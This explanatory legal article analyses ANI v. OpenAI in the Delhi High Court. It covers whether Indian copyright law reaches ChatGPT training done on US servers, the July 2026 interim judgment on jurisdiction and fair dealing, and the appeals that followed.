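# Can Indian publishers sue foreign AI companies over training done abroad? The exposure at stake in OpenAI's appeal in Delhi

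## What is the dispute between ANI and OpenAI about?

*ANI v. OpenAI* is a copyright suit in the Delhi High Court about the use of news reports to build ChatGPT. Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, filed it in November 2024 against OpenAI, the California company that makes the chatbot. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT on servers in the United States, so much of the case depends on whether Indian copyright law covers training done abroad. If it does, Indian publishers, record companies and authors can bring similar claims in India against foreign developers that used their work. Otherwise, they may have to bring claims about training in foreign courts.

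ANI sells news to other media. It has more than 100 bureaus in India and elsewhere, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS (2026), and it supplies wire copy to newspapers and websites, edited feeds to television channels and audio clips to radio stations. Reuters owns 26% of the agency but has said that it is not involved in its business practices or operations, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). Because ANI's customers republish its reports on their own sites, a developer that avoids ANI's site can still collect the same text elsewhere.

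ANI makes two copyright claims, which Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court labelled the training claim and the output claim in his July 2026 judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026). The training claim is that OpenAI copied and stored ANI's works to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those works. ANI also complains that ChatGPT makes up information and attributes it to ANI, but this complaint concerns ANI's reputation and is not among the issues the court set out to decide.

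OpenAI denies infringement on both counts. According to CMS, it argues that copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, that its models do not store or reproduce identical copies of their training material, and that none of the training takes place in India.

### How training and retrieval work

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of words and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Justice Bansal described how developers build one before he turned to the law, and his account is a fair guide to what the parties dispute.

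The developer first gathers text, typically hundreds of billions of words. Most of it comes from automatic crawls of public web pages, and some is licensed. Filters remove poor or harmful material. Software then cuts the remaining text into small pieces (tokens), gives each a number, and converts each number into a vector, a list of numbers that represents some of the token's meaning. During training, the model receives passages with a word or phrase hidden and predicts the missing text. The training software compares the prediction with the original and adjusts the model to make its next prediction slightly better. After many rounds, the developer trains the model further on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it can summarise, translate or reply to a question instead of only continuing a sentence.

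Two features of this process matter for copyright. First, the developer needs a copy of the text to begin training. ANI's training claim concerns that copying and storage, regardless of what the finished model retains. Second, a model can sometimes store a passage closely enough to repeat it, which engineers call memorisation. ANI told the court that OpenAI itself admits this can happen when the same passage appears repeatedly in the training data. This could easily apply to syndicated news, since many outlets publish the same text.

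Retrieval happens after training, when someone uses the chatbot. The system takes the user's question, searches a source outside the training data, and passes what it finds to the model, which writes an answer from that material and what it learned in training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a chatbot discuss news published after the model was trained.

An answer that resembles an ANI report has at least two possible explanations. One of ANI's examples concerned its interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother, which ANI had translated from Hindi into English. ChatGPT might have memorised ANI's text during training, or it might have fetched a page carrying the interview just before it replied. If it fetched the page, the answer isn't evidence of what OpenAI copied for training. Justice Bansal provisionally thought that retrieval accounted for the answers ANI had put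 before him.

The training claim and the output claim also concern acts in different places. OpenAI stored and processed its training data in the United States, while the answers appeared in Delhi in response to ANI's prompts. Any infringement in the answers therefore clearly happened in India, but the location of any infringement in training is the main thing in dispute.

### The case from 2024 to November 2026

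On 3 October 2024, before the case began, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its digital content for 7.5 million US dollars. OpenAI did not take the licence, and that month it put ANI's domain, aninews.in, on a blocklist.

The first hearing was on 19 November 2024. ANI wanted immediate orders to stop OpenAI from storing or using its works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to them wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. Justice Bansal declined to grant these orders that day because the matter was complex and needed a detailed hearing, according to Informist's *Delhi HC summons OpenAI on copyright infringement suit by ANI* (2024). OpenAI's counsel objected at once to the court's territorial jurisdiction. He also told the judge about the blocklist, which would keep ANI's domain out of future training. That assurance did not cover text OpenAI had already collected, or ANI's reports on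 other sites.

In his order of that date, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), the judge framed four issues:

1. whether storing ANI's material to train ChatGPT infringes copyright;
2. whether using that material to generate answers infringes copyright;
3. whether OpenAI's use is "fair use" under section 52 of the Copyright Act, 1957;
4. whether Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

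Justice Bansal later corrected the wording of the third issue. Fair use is an open-ended American standard. The Indian Act instead uses the term "fair dealing", which section 52(1)(a) permits without a licence only for listed purposes, one of which is "private or personal use, including research".

The fourth issue contains two questions, which the July judgment treats separately. One is jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. The other is territorial reach, or whether the Copyright Act applies to something done wholly or partly abroad. A Delhi judge could have the power to hear a suit against OpenAI and still conclude that the Act does not govern copying in the United States.

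Because the questions were new, the judge also appointed two *amici curiae*, who advise a court without representing either side. They were Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising lawyer, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University. The two gave him opposite advice on whether the Act applies to training done abroad.

Others soon wanted to be heard. By late January 2025 book publishers and almost a dozen digital media outlets, some of them owned by the Adani and Ambani business groups, had asked to join, as The Star's *OpenAI seeks to block Indian media groups from copyright lawsuit* (2025) reported. On 4 July 2025 Justice Bansal admitted six interveners. Three broadly supported ANI:

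- the Federation of Indian Publishers, which represents the publishing industry;
- the Digital News Publishers Association, whose members include The Times Group, Hindustan Times, India Today Group and The Hindu, according to Jha, in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*;
- the Indian Music Industry, the record producers' body.

OpenAI had the support of Flux Labs AI, a start-up that works with generative AI, and two policy think tanks, IGAP Project and the Broadband India Forum.

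The judge confined all six interveners to arguing the legal issues. They could try to shape the law but had no claims of their own before the court, so the July judgment does not rule on any particular song, textbook or newspaper other than ANI's material. A publisher that wants an order or damages for its own works needs to file its own suit.

The court heard argument on 21 dates between February 2025 and 27 March 2026, when the judge reserved judgment. On 24 July 2026, he gave a 135-page judgment refusing ANI the interim injunction it had asked for. He concluded that Indian copyright law can apply to OpenAI's training even though the servers were in the United States, but that the training was lawful because it was fair dealing. He also rejected the output claim at this stage, finding that the answers ANI complained of were not substantially similar to its articles.

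Both sides have since challenged the part of the judgment that went against them. ANI appealed against the refusal of the injunction, arguing among other things that the judge had stretched the research exception to cover large-scale commercial exploitation. Srivastava reports in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* that Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice on that appeal on 15 September 2026. Issuing notice formally calls on the other side to respond and implies no view of who is right. On 21 November, OpenAI filed its own challenge to the finding that Indian law applies to the training. The court listed the matter for 5 December.

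### What an interim ruling settles

All the decisions so far are interim. A trial can be years away when a suit begins, so a claimant who fears harm in the meantime may ask for an interim injunction, an order restraining the other side until the trial is over. The interim application alone took twenty months in this case.

A judge deciding such an application asks whether the claimant has a prima facie case, meaning one that looks good enough on first examination, rather than whether the claimant will win. The judge also considers which side would suffer more if the order went the wrong way (the balance of convenience) and whether the claimant faces harm that money could not repair afterwards. Justice Bansal treated the public interest as a fourth consideration.

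ANI failed on every one of these. The judge thought money could compensate ANI if it won at trial, since it had offered to license its content for 7.5 million dollars, whereas an injunction might do OpenAI harm that money could not undo. He added that ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or lost syndication income, and that an injunction would affect millions of ChatGPT users in India. Because these reasons do not depend on his reading of the Copyright Act, ANI could persuade the appeal judges that he was wrong about fair dealing and still not get an injunction.

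The copyright findings are prima facie too, which limits how far anyone can rely on them. The judge took his description of how models work from the parties' submissions, the advisers and general knowledge, without a trial to test it. In paragraph 274 he wrote that his observations "would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". The finding on reach is especially guarded. He wrote that "it cannot be said at this stage" that applying the Act to the alleged infringement through training would give it effect outside India. He did not declare that Indian law governs the training of ChatGPT, although news reports understandably shorten his finding to something like that. After a trial, he or another judge could decide either question the other way.

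A single judge of the High Court will eventually try the main case. Meanwhile, the challenges to the July judgment go to a Division Bench, two judges of the same court, who can uphold the single judge's conclusions or replace them. The losing side can then ask the Supreme Court of India for permission to appeal, which the court may refuse. The final judgment after trial could be appealed in the same way.

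### Why the finding on reach matters beyond the suit

ANI's appeal helps explain why OpenAI is challenging a judgment it won in July. Fair dealing currently protects OpenAI from the training claim. If the Division Bench accepted ANI's argument that commercial training falls outside that exception, and the finding that the Act reaches training abroad still stood, OpenAI would have lost its two main answers to the claim. A ruling that the Act does not reach training abroad would protect OpenAI even if fair dealing failed.

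The fair dealing finding applies less readily to other cases than the finding on reach, because it rests partly on facts about ANI and OpenAI. Justice Bansal saw no evidence that ChatGPT was replacing ANI's news, and a textbook publisher or record label with proof of lost sales might fare differently under the same test. The finding on reach depends much less on who is suing. Its starting point is that OpenAI accessed ANI's works from India before storing them overseas, and the same could be true of any foreign developer whose crawlers visit Indian sites.

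*Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, describes the July order as the country's first judicial examination of how territorial jurisdiction applies to cross-border AI training. The order is provisional, but lawyers on both sides of the next case will start from it. While it stands, a foreign AI company sued in India over training has to be ready to defend what it did with the works. According to The Express Tribune, a win for OpenAI could leave local publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. Their training claims would then fail before any judge considered whether the use was fair, even if they had strong evidence of lost sales.

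## Does Indian copyright law reach AI training done abroad?

Justice Bansal provisionally concluded that Indian copyright law can reach AI training done abroad. He explained why in only seven paragraphs of the Delhi High Court's July judgment in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026). In paragraph 44, he separated jurisdiction, which depends mainly on where the parties do business, from territorial reach, which depends on where the copying took place.

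OpenAI at first argued, in its written reply to the suit, that its servers and training data were abroad and that ChatGPT's availability in India did not give Indian courts jurisdiction, according to Bar and Bench's *OpenAI tells Delhi High Court it lacks jurisdiction to hear ANI copyright*. Its counsel, Amit Sibal, later distinguished two causes of action in ANI's suit, one about training and one about answers, and argued that ANI had to establish jurisdiction for each. On that argument, a Delhi court that could hear a complaint about answers would not automatically have power over a complaint about copying in the United States.

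### Can a Delhi court hear the suit?

Under section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff may ordinarily sue where the defendant lives or carries on business, or where any part of the cause of action (the facts that give a right to sue) arises. For an author or a small publisher, this could mean pursuing an infringer in a distant city, so section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves live or carry on business. The Federation of Indian Publishers cited the Supreme Court decisions in *Exphar v. Eupharma* (2004) and *Dabur v. K.R. Industries* (2008) to show that section 62 adds to section 20 and does not replace it.

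ANI has its registered office and principal place of business in Delhi, which OpenAI did not dispute. Justice Bansal held that this was enough for jurisdiction under section 62(2), wherever OpenAI kept its servers. He also found jurisdiction under section 20, because OpenAI admitted that it offers its services to people in Delhi and because the answers ANI complained of appeared there.

The news publishers and record producers had also argued for jurisdiction under *Banyan Tree v. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009). In that case, a Division Bench of the same court considered when running a website brings its operator within a court's jurisdiction, and it looked for evidence that the operator had deliberately sought business in the court's area. OpenAI's paying subscribers in Delhi would help to show that. OpenAI replied that the test could not create jurisdiction over events outside India. The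 judge did not need this argument and did not mention *Banyan Tree* in his analysis.

OpenAI also relied on a clause in ChatGPT's terms of use that sends disputes to San Francisco courts. The company raised this clause early, according to WebJosh's *OpenAI cites US roots to dodge India courts*, a repost of a Reuters report. At the hearings, Sibal used it only against the output claim. This makes sense because people accept ChatGPT's terms when they use it, as ANI did to produce its examples, but a publisher doesn't accept them when a crawler collects its pages.

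ANI answered that infringement does not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users, and that a contract cannot waive the right to sue under section 62. Justice Bansal upheld jurisdiction without discussing the clause. OpenAI could raise it again at trial, but it would be of little use against a training claim.

An Indian publisher can probably get into court fairly easily. An office in India should satisfy section 62(2), and the reporting on OpenAI's November challenge doesn't indicate that the company still contests this part of the judgment.

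### How the judge applied the Act to training

Justice Bansal agreed with OpenAI that the Act has no force outside India, writing in paragraph 51 that there could be "no doubt" about it. But he reasoned that the Act could apply to OpenAI's training without having force abroad, because the relevant events started in India. OpenAI accessed ANI's works from India, transmitted them abroad and stored them on American servers. He called the storage "a terminal step in the chain of events" and thought nothing in the Act required him to examine that step alone.

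He added that if only the place of storage mattered, infringers could escape Indian copyright law by moving the last step to a server abroad.

Justice Bansal thought that two earlier decisions of the Delhi High Court supported him. In *Blueberry Books v. Google India* (2016), Amazon, one of the defendants, admitted doing business in India but said that the alleged infringement had happened only in the United States. A Division Bench did not accept this defence. In *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* (2022), owners of course materials sued the messaging service Telegram. Another single judge held that Telegram's decision to keep its servers in Singapore could not leave these owners without a remedy. The judge wrote that, with cloud computing, conventional ideas of territoriality "cannot be strictly applied". Justice Bansal thought this reasoning applied fully to ANI's case.

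In paragraph 54, the judge also responded to Sibal's point that ANI had to establish jurisdiction for each cause of action. He was "not inclined to separate the two causes of action" because ANI's output claim rested on OpenAI's training and the output appeared in Delhi.

The judge was more confident about jurisdiction than about the Act's reach. He provisionally held in paragraph 48 that his court had jurisdiction, but made only the guarded finding in paragraph 55 on reach. AZB & Partners therefore treat whether the Act governs all aspects of overseas training as a question for the trial.

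The chain in paragraph 51 ends at the American servers and does not include ChatGPT's answers. Paragraph 54 separately links training to those answers, and ANI could lose that argument and still rely on the access from India. Commentators have merged the two. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (LiveLaw, 2026), by the NALSAR University of Law researchers Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu, describes training and output as a single continuous process. *Llama in India* (TechnoLlama), by the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, gives a similar account.

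The court's two advisers had disagreed on this point, though both agreed with ANI that the court had jurisdiction under section 62(2). Adarsh Ramanujan argued that the training claim had to be seen as a whole, which would include accessing the data in India and sending it abroad before storage. Arul George Scaria thought that accessing data from India was not enough to bring the infringement under the Indian Act when the entire training process took place elsewhere. He pointed out that Getty Images had not pressed its own training claim in Britain, for much the same reason. The judge's reasoning closely follows Ramanujan's submission. Unfortunately, he did not directly answer Scaria, who had no general objection to the suit.

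### What OpenAI and ANI now argue

OpenAI's filing of 21 November disputes the first step in this reasoning. The company argues that access alone infringes nothing, and that what it does on servers outside India is beyond the reach of Indian law. The Express Tribune quotes the filing: "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India". A Chinese account of the same Reuters report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI反问印度法院* (2026), adds that OpenAI does not think accessing public content from India and transmitting it abroad places the training in India. It also notes that OpenAI does not challenge the fair dealing finding.

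The word "admittedly" overstates what ANI has conceded. Nobody disputes that OpenAI stores its data and trains its models abroad, but ANI disputes that its claim concerns only those acts. In a statement to Reuters, it said that Indian law governs the training because OpenAI begins by collecting material from ANI's own site in India. ANI also said the appeal would test whether a company earning billions could rely on an exception for private use and research. That complaint is about fair dealing and gives no reason to think the copying happened in India.

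OpenAI wants to be able to argue that the Copyright Act does not reach training done abroad, in case ANI's appeal defeats its fair dealing defence. The Act's wording gives that argument some support. Section 1(2) provides only that the Act "extends to the whole of India", whereas the Information Technology Act, 2000 expressly covers certain contraventions outside the country. LiveLaw notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to comply with EU copyright rules wherever they trained them. India's Copyright Act has no similar provision.

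This doesn't fully answer Justice Bansal, because he accepted that the Act applies only within India. He claimed that part of the relevant conduct took place there. Testing that claim requires looking at what a crawler does.

### Does a crawler infringe copyright in India?

Copyright gives an owner control over a fixed list of acts. For a written work, the list in section 14 of the Act includes reproducing it, communicating it to the public and translating it, but not reading it. To infringe, someone must do one of the listed acts without permission, and Indian law applies only if that act happened at least partly in India.

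Suppose that OpenAI's crawler, running on a computer in the United States, requests a page from ANI's site. The site's host sends the page, as it would for any reader, and the crawler saves it. Justice Bansal provisionally held that storing works in this way exercises the reproduction right in section 14(a)(i). But the storing took place in the United States. In his paragraphs on reach, he did not name any act listed in section 14 that OpenAI had performed in India.

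The chain argument has a serious gap. The links that connect the chain to India are accessing a page and sending it, neither of which is obviously an infringement, while the link that could be one is abroad. Srivastava's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply* quotes Sibal as insisting at an earlier hearing that any infringing act "must take place in the four corners of this country".

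ANI could argue that a smaller act of reproduction takes place inside India. Network equipment briefly holds fragments of a page as it leaves the country, and these could count as copies. This argument probably wouldn't help ANI much, because Section 52 permits transient storage that is purely part of the technical process of transmission. A claim based on communication to the public is no stronger, since ANI itself made the page public.

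A stronger reply is that copying requires both an original and somewhere to put the copy, so when the original is in Delhi and the copy is in the United States, it seems reasonable to say that the copying happens partly in each place. If someone in California remotely operated a scanner in a Delhi library and saved the images at home, few people would conclude that nothing had happened in India. A crawler likewise causes a computer in India to send a work abroad.

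The comparison is imperfect because the library never agreed to the scanning, whereas ANI set up its site to send pages to anyone who requests them. But letting people read a page is different from letting a company keep it for training, and the Act does not specify that reproduction happens only where the copy ends up. This is probably ANI's best argument that Indian copyright law reaches training done abroad. It would also give the appeal judges a listed act that took place partly in India, which the July judgment lacks.

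The judge's worry about evasion is a weaker reason to apply Indian law than it might seem, because a company evades that law only if the law would otherwise have applied, which is the point in dispute. An American company that trains its models in America has not moved anything offshore.

The worry is more convincing when applied to an Indian developer. If only the place of storage mattered, a company in Bengaluru could avoid the Act by renting computers in Singapore to train on Indian newspapers, while a competitor that trained at home would have to comply. A court could sensibly prefer a reading of the Act that avoids this odd result, but only if the text allows that reading, because the result can't by itself make access count as reproduction.

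### Do *Neetu Singh* and *Blueberry Books* help?

*Neetu Singh* is a weaker precedent for ANI than the July judgment suggests. Telegram's servers were in Singapore, but people were circulating the course materials in India, as Justice Bansal himself noted in paragraph 53. Because the infringement was happening in India, Telegram could hardly use the location of its servers as a defence. OpenAI drew this distinction at the hearings. It keeps its training copies on its own servers, and nobody in India receives them.

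The passage that Justice Bansal quoted also deals mainly with whether Indian courts may hear such disputes and grant a remedy. It is good authority on jurisdiction, which ANI had already established by other means, but weaker authority on whether copying in another country infringes copyright under the Indian Act.

ANI can still rely on the reasoning behind the decision. The judge in *Neetu Singh* objected to letting a company defeat Indian owners' rights through its choice of server location, and that objection applies whatever the servers are used for. The judge also described territoriality as having to adapt to cloud storage. If a court accepts this as a general principle, the differences between a messaging service and a language model matter less. But the court would be extending *Neetu Singh* to new facts, and it would need to explain why it made no difference that nothing was circulated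 in India.

*Blueberry Books* carries more formal weight because a Division Bench decided it. Division Benches of a High Court ordinarily follow one another's decisions or refer any disagreement to a larger bench, so the judges hearing the ANI appeal cannot simply disregard it. However, in the paragraph that Justice Bansal set out, the *Blueberry Books* bench was considering Amazon's assertions that it restricted downloads and that there had been only 33. The bench called these assertions contentious and declined to take Amazon's word for them, because doing so would have conclusively shut out the plaintiff's rights.

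That is a refusal to decide disputed facts too early, not a ruling that the Act covers copying in the United States. In ANI's case, the parties agree on where the training happened. Oddly, the Delhi High Court records OpenAI as relying on *Blueberry Books* in one paragraph and as calling Scaria's reliance on it misplaced in another.

The case may nevertheless support the cautious form of Justice Bansal's finding. No witness has yet given evidence on the factual questions of where OpenAI's crawlers ran, what they collected and which computers responded to them. A court could follow *Blueberry Books* and decline to reject the training claim until it has that evidence. This would let the claim proceed without establishing that the Act applies.

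### Can ChatGPT's answers bring the training within the Act?

Paragraph 54 depends on a connection between the training abroad and the answers in Delhi. But the judge provisionally found that those answers came from retrieval, so the examples meant to connect the training to India had little to do with the training.

Guadamuz finds this the only dubious part of the ruling. He argues in TechnoLlama that training and output are separate acts, and that joining them does what the territorial limit is supposed to prevent. Srinivas and Vinu also criticise the judge for conflating the two, and note that his approach allows an Indian court to reach conduct that occurred mostly abroad as long as it has some link to India.

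One of ANI's two possible replies is procedural. Courts generally decide whether they can hear a claim based on what the plaintiff alleges, before anyone has proved it. ANI alleged that OpenAI's training produced the answers, and the later finding about retrieval was provisional. This is a fair defence of hearing the two claims together. It is less persuasive on whether Indian copyright law reaches training done abroad, since a plaintiff cannot extend a statute through how it drafts its complaint.

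The other, technical reply is that even when ChatGPT retrieves a page, the model relies on its training to write the answer. In that sense, every answer it gives in Delhi depends on the training done in America.

But this connection holds for all answers and all training data. A recipe that ChatGPT gives to someone in Delhi depends on the same training as a summary of an ANI report. If this connection were enough, the Act would cover the copying of every work in the training data, including works whose owners have no connection to India, as soon as one person in India used the chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's own statement that the Act does not extend beyond India. A narrower rule would cover training on a particular work only if an answer reproduces that work. This rule would be easier to defend, but ANI could not satisfy it on the July findings.

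OpenAI's description of its own process might help ANI a little. Sibal, arguing that storage did not infringe, told the court that it is "only an intermediate step" towards using the non-expressive elements of text, such as grammar and sentence structure. The judge treated storage as the last step. But if it is an intermediate step, the process continues beyond the American servers, and ANI could argue that a process that began in India also ends there, with a commercial service. ANI would still have to identify an infringing act at the start or end of the process.

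### What if the text did not come from India?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that OpenAI copied ANI's reports from a website in India. According to AZB & Partners' account of the judgment, the court provisionally found that OpenAI obtained the works from ANI's freely accessible site. That finding helped OpenAI on fair dealing, because it meant the company had not used pirated copies or bypassed a paywall. It also helps ANI argue that Indian copyright law reaches OpenAI's conduct. A trial might show that the facts are more complicated.

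Justice Bansal noted that developers usually take web text from existing collections such as that of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that crawls the web and publishes the results for download. A developer that downloads this archive may never send a request to any Indian site. Srivastava reports that ANI accused OpenAI of taking text from ANI's subscribers as well as from ANI's own site.

An Indian web address also doesn't prove that a page came from India. Many news sites use content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of pages on computers around the world and answer each visitor from a nearby one. A crawler in the United States might therefore receive an Indian newspaper's page from a computer in that country. In his seven paragraphs on reach, Justice Bansal cited no evidence about where ANI's pages were stored when OpenAI's crawler read them.

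The possibilities differ a good deal in how well they fit his reasoning:

| Where the developer got the text | What happened in India | Fit with the chain in paragraph 51 |
|---|---|---|
| ANI's site, from a computer in India | That computer sent the page abroad | Good |
| ANI's site, from a computer abroad | ANI wrote and published the report | Weak, because no page left India at the developer's request |
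| An Indian subscriber's site | The subscriber's computer may have sent the page abroad | Good if it did |
| A foreign subscriber's site | ANI supplied the report under licence | Poor |
| Common Crawl's archive | Common Crawl may earlier have collected the page from India | Uncertain, because someone else accessed it |

ANI's argument about memorisation relies on syndication, but the more widely a report appears, the harder it is to show that a particular copy came from India.

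For Common Crawl, ANI's best reply is that the judge's chain does not require one company to carry out every step. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the Act by letting someone else do the crawling, which would be as easy as renting a foreign server. But if the chain can include other people's conduct, it has no clear end. A student in Canada who downloads the archive would be storing works that somebody once accessed from India, and presumably few judges would want the Indian Act to apply to that student. A court could apply the Act only to developers that commissioned the crawl or knew what was in it, but the July judgment does not make that distinction.

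For the foreign subscriber and the foreign computer, ANI would have to argue that how a page was routed shouldn't matter, because the report, its owner and its newsroom are all Indian. The argument is appealing, but it makes the law's reach depend on who owns the work, whereas the judge had made it depend on what happened in India.

The rules of proof give ANI an advantage, even though OpenAI knows where its crawlers ran and which collections it used and ANI does not. Indian evidence law can require a party to prove facts that are especially within its own knowledge, and a trial judge can order the disclosure of documents. If the appeal judges think the source of the copy matters, they therefore have a good reason to let the trial court decide whether Indian copyright law reaches training done abroad.

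### What can the appeal judges do with the finding?

No published report identifies the procedural form of OpenAI's challenge. The Express Tribune calls it both a "filing" and an "appeal", and 凤凰网 uses the Chinese word for an application. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, parties normally appeal against an order, and the July order gave OpenAI what it wanted by refusing an injunction against it. If the other side appeals, a respondent in that position can file a cross-objection asking the court to reverse a finding that went against it. A separate appeal might face the objection that OpenAI had lost nothing it could appeal against. Either way, OpenAI could probably defend the July order by arguing that the judge was wrong about the law's reach.

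In *Wander v. Antox* (1990), the Supreme Court held that appeal courts reviewing interim injunction decisions should not substitute their own discretion for the first judge's unless that judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored settled legal principles. This is mostly a problem for ANI, which needs to overturn the refusal of an injunction. The rule gives less protection to the finding on the Act's reach, because whether accessing a page in India can bring foreign storage under the Act is largely a question of law, and appeal judges are freer to correct a legal error than to reweigh the balance of convenience.

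The Division Bench may also decide that it doesn't need to settle where the training legally took place. It can dismiss ANI's appeal if it agrees with Justice Bansal on any ground sufficient to refuse the injunction, such as the lack of proven harm. The guarded wording of paragraph 55 makes that easier, since there is no firm declaration to set aside.

On 15 September the Division Bench declined to restrain OpenAI immediately because it would not make an order without hearing the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026). The next hearing was listed for 5 December, but no news report of it had appeared by 6 December, so it is not publicly known whether the judges heard argument on whether Indian copyright law reaches training abroad or adjourned. Justice Bansal's finding still stands unless they made an unreported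 order.

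## What must a publisher prove once Indian law applies?

In July, Justice Bansal provisionally accepted that the Copyright Act could apply to OpenAI's training because OpenAI had accessed ANI's reports from India. ANI still lost on both of its claims. OpenAI's November filing challenges only part of his ruling, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reported. Even if that challenge fails, the next publisher to sue will have to deal with the rest of the ruling.

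A publisher has to show that it owns the work and that the developer did something with it that section 14 reserves for the owner. The developer can then rely on section 52, which lists acts that do not infringe. ANI did fairly well at proving its side of the training claim, but the claim failed because of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI disputed that ANI owned the articles on its site, but the judge accepted ANI's ownership for now, based on a sample contract under which ANI owns what its journalists create.

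### Is storing a work the same as copying it?

Under section 14(a)(i), the owner of a literary work has the exclusive right to reproduce it, which includes "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". Parliament added those words in 1994 to cover digital copies. OpenAI asked the judge not to read them literally, arguing that storage was an intermediate step and that it did not store the text for people to read. Scaria thought that the Act mentions storing only as an example of reproducing, and that storage alone therefore does not infringe copyright.

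Justice Bansal preferred Ramanujan's view that storing a work even once is enough. He held that temporary storage counts, so deleting the text after training makes no difference, and that the developer's purpose is irrelevant at this stage. This seems right on the statute's wording. A complete electronic copy of an article is a reproduction in any ordinary sense, even though Scaria is correct that owners have no separate right over storage.

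The finding helps publishers because OpenAI admits that it stores training text at least temporarily, so they don't have to prove what remains inside the model afterwards. The judge did not decide whether tokens, vectors or the finished model are also copies, and Ramanujan thought that at least the questions about tokens and vectors needed a trial.

However, the owner's rights under section 14 are "subject to the provisions of this Act", including section 52. If storing a work for training is fair dealing, it does not infringe.

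### How did training count as private use and research?

Section 52(1)(a) permits fair dealing for private or personal use (including research), criticism or review, and reporting current events. OpenAI relied only on the first purpose. Justice Bansal asked whether OpenAI's purpose was on the list (the purpose test) and then whether its dealing was fair (the fairness test).

ANI wanted the judge to read section 52 narrowly, as an exception to the owner's rights, but he read it broadly, as a statement of users' rights. He drew on *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law library that photocopied material for lawyers. Geist (2026), a Canadian copyright scholar, regards that case as the foundation of the Delhi ruling on fair dealing. This is a little surprising, because Sudheendra (2026), a law student writing for the Indian blog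 SpicyIP, reported that the judge had said during the hearings that he would not rely on foreign precedents.

ANI mainly objected that OpenAI trains its models to make money. The judge replied that Parliament excludes commercial use explicitly when it wants to. Section 52(1)(ad), for example, permits copies of computer programs only for "non-commercial personal use", but section 52(1)(a) has no such limit. A paid reviewer can rely on its exception for reviews, and a news agency on its exception for current events.

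He also distinguished two cases in which commercial defendants had lost, one that had published old examination papers and one that had streamed music. Both had supplied the works themselves to the public and tried to rely on their customers' private use, whereas OpenAI does not share its training data.

That last point also answered the argument that a company's use cannot be "private". Justice Bansal cited dictionary definitions under which a company can have private matters, and reasoned that "private" would be redundant if it meant the same as "personal". Since only the models can access the stored text, he thought the use was "purely private".

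He gave "research" its dictionary meaning of careful study or investigation, and described it as a closed activity that comes before some output, such as a book or a new drug. Training seemed to him to fit this description. He accepted that Parliament could not have had language models in mind when it last amended the section in 2012, but Indian courts can give old words an updated meaning. The Supreme Court did so when it allowed expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 statute that mentioned only "science", art and similar subjects. He held, on the same principle, that machines can do research.

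### Does the closed list leave room for AI training?

ANI disputes this reading in its appeal. According to Srivastava, ANI argues that India has a closed list of permitted purposes and that Parliament did not include commercial exploitation at scale on it. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) gives the same account of the appeal.

The judge answers ANI's argument about commerce well, because other clauses of section 52 contain the limit that ANI wants to read into this one. ANI would do better to focus on the word "private". Ramanujan told the court that OpenAI's training process is private but its use of the works is not, because the training produces a service for the public. The judge replied that nobody outside sees the training data, but this treats "private" as little more than "secret". A coaching company that copied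 a rival's textbooks in its back office to design a paid course would also keep the copies secret, and it isn't obvious that Parliament meant to call that private use.

The section's history gives Ramanujan some support. Parliament replaced "private study" with "private use" in 1994 because a narrow reading of the old words might lead to "harassment to public". Justice Bansal took this as evidence that Parliament kept widening the exception. It did, but its stated concern was for members of the public, whose situation is very different from that of a company copying hundreds of billions of words.

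Srinivas and Vinu object in LiveLaw that India has no statutory exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. In their view, the judge used interpretation to create an exception that Parliament has not enacted. The Federation of Indian Publishers had argued at the hearings that copying for this purpose infringes unless a provision permits it.

The absence of a specific exception for text mining doesn't prove much by itself, because Parliament had no need to mention text mining if "research" already covers it. The more serious difficulty is that a legislature writing such an exception can attach conditions, as the European Union did by letting owners opt out of commercial text and data mining. Justice Bansal's reading gives Indian developers and their foreign competitors an exception without that condition.

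His definition of research is also very wide. Almost every company studies something privately before it launches a product, so most internal copying would pass the purpose test. Canadian courts accept a low threshold at this stage and rely on the fairness test to exclude abuses. This approach can work only if the fairness test is demanding.

### Was OpenAI's use fair?

Justice Bansal found no single test of fairness in the Indian cases, and he accepted that the American four-factor test does not apply in India. He therefore chose three factors to suit the facts:

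- whether OpenAI used ANI's works only for training;
- whether that use competes with ANI or damages its legitimate interests;
- whether ChatGPT serves the public interest.

He decided all three for OpenAI. He found that ANI had shown no use of its works other than for training. On competition, he contrasted ANI's business of reporting and syndicating news with ChatGPT's many functions, and thought that ChatGPT's short news summaries with links did not replace ANI's articles. He added that ANI had offered only "bare averments" of lost market share or subscription income. On the public interest, he mentioned education, translation, scientific research and tools for people with disabilities.

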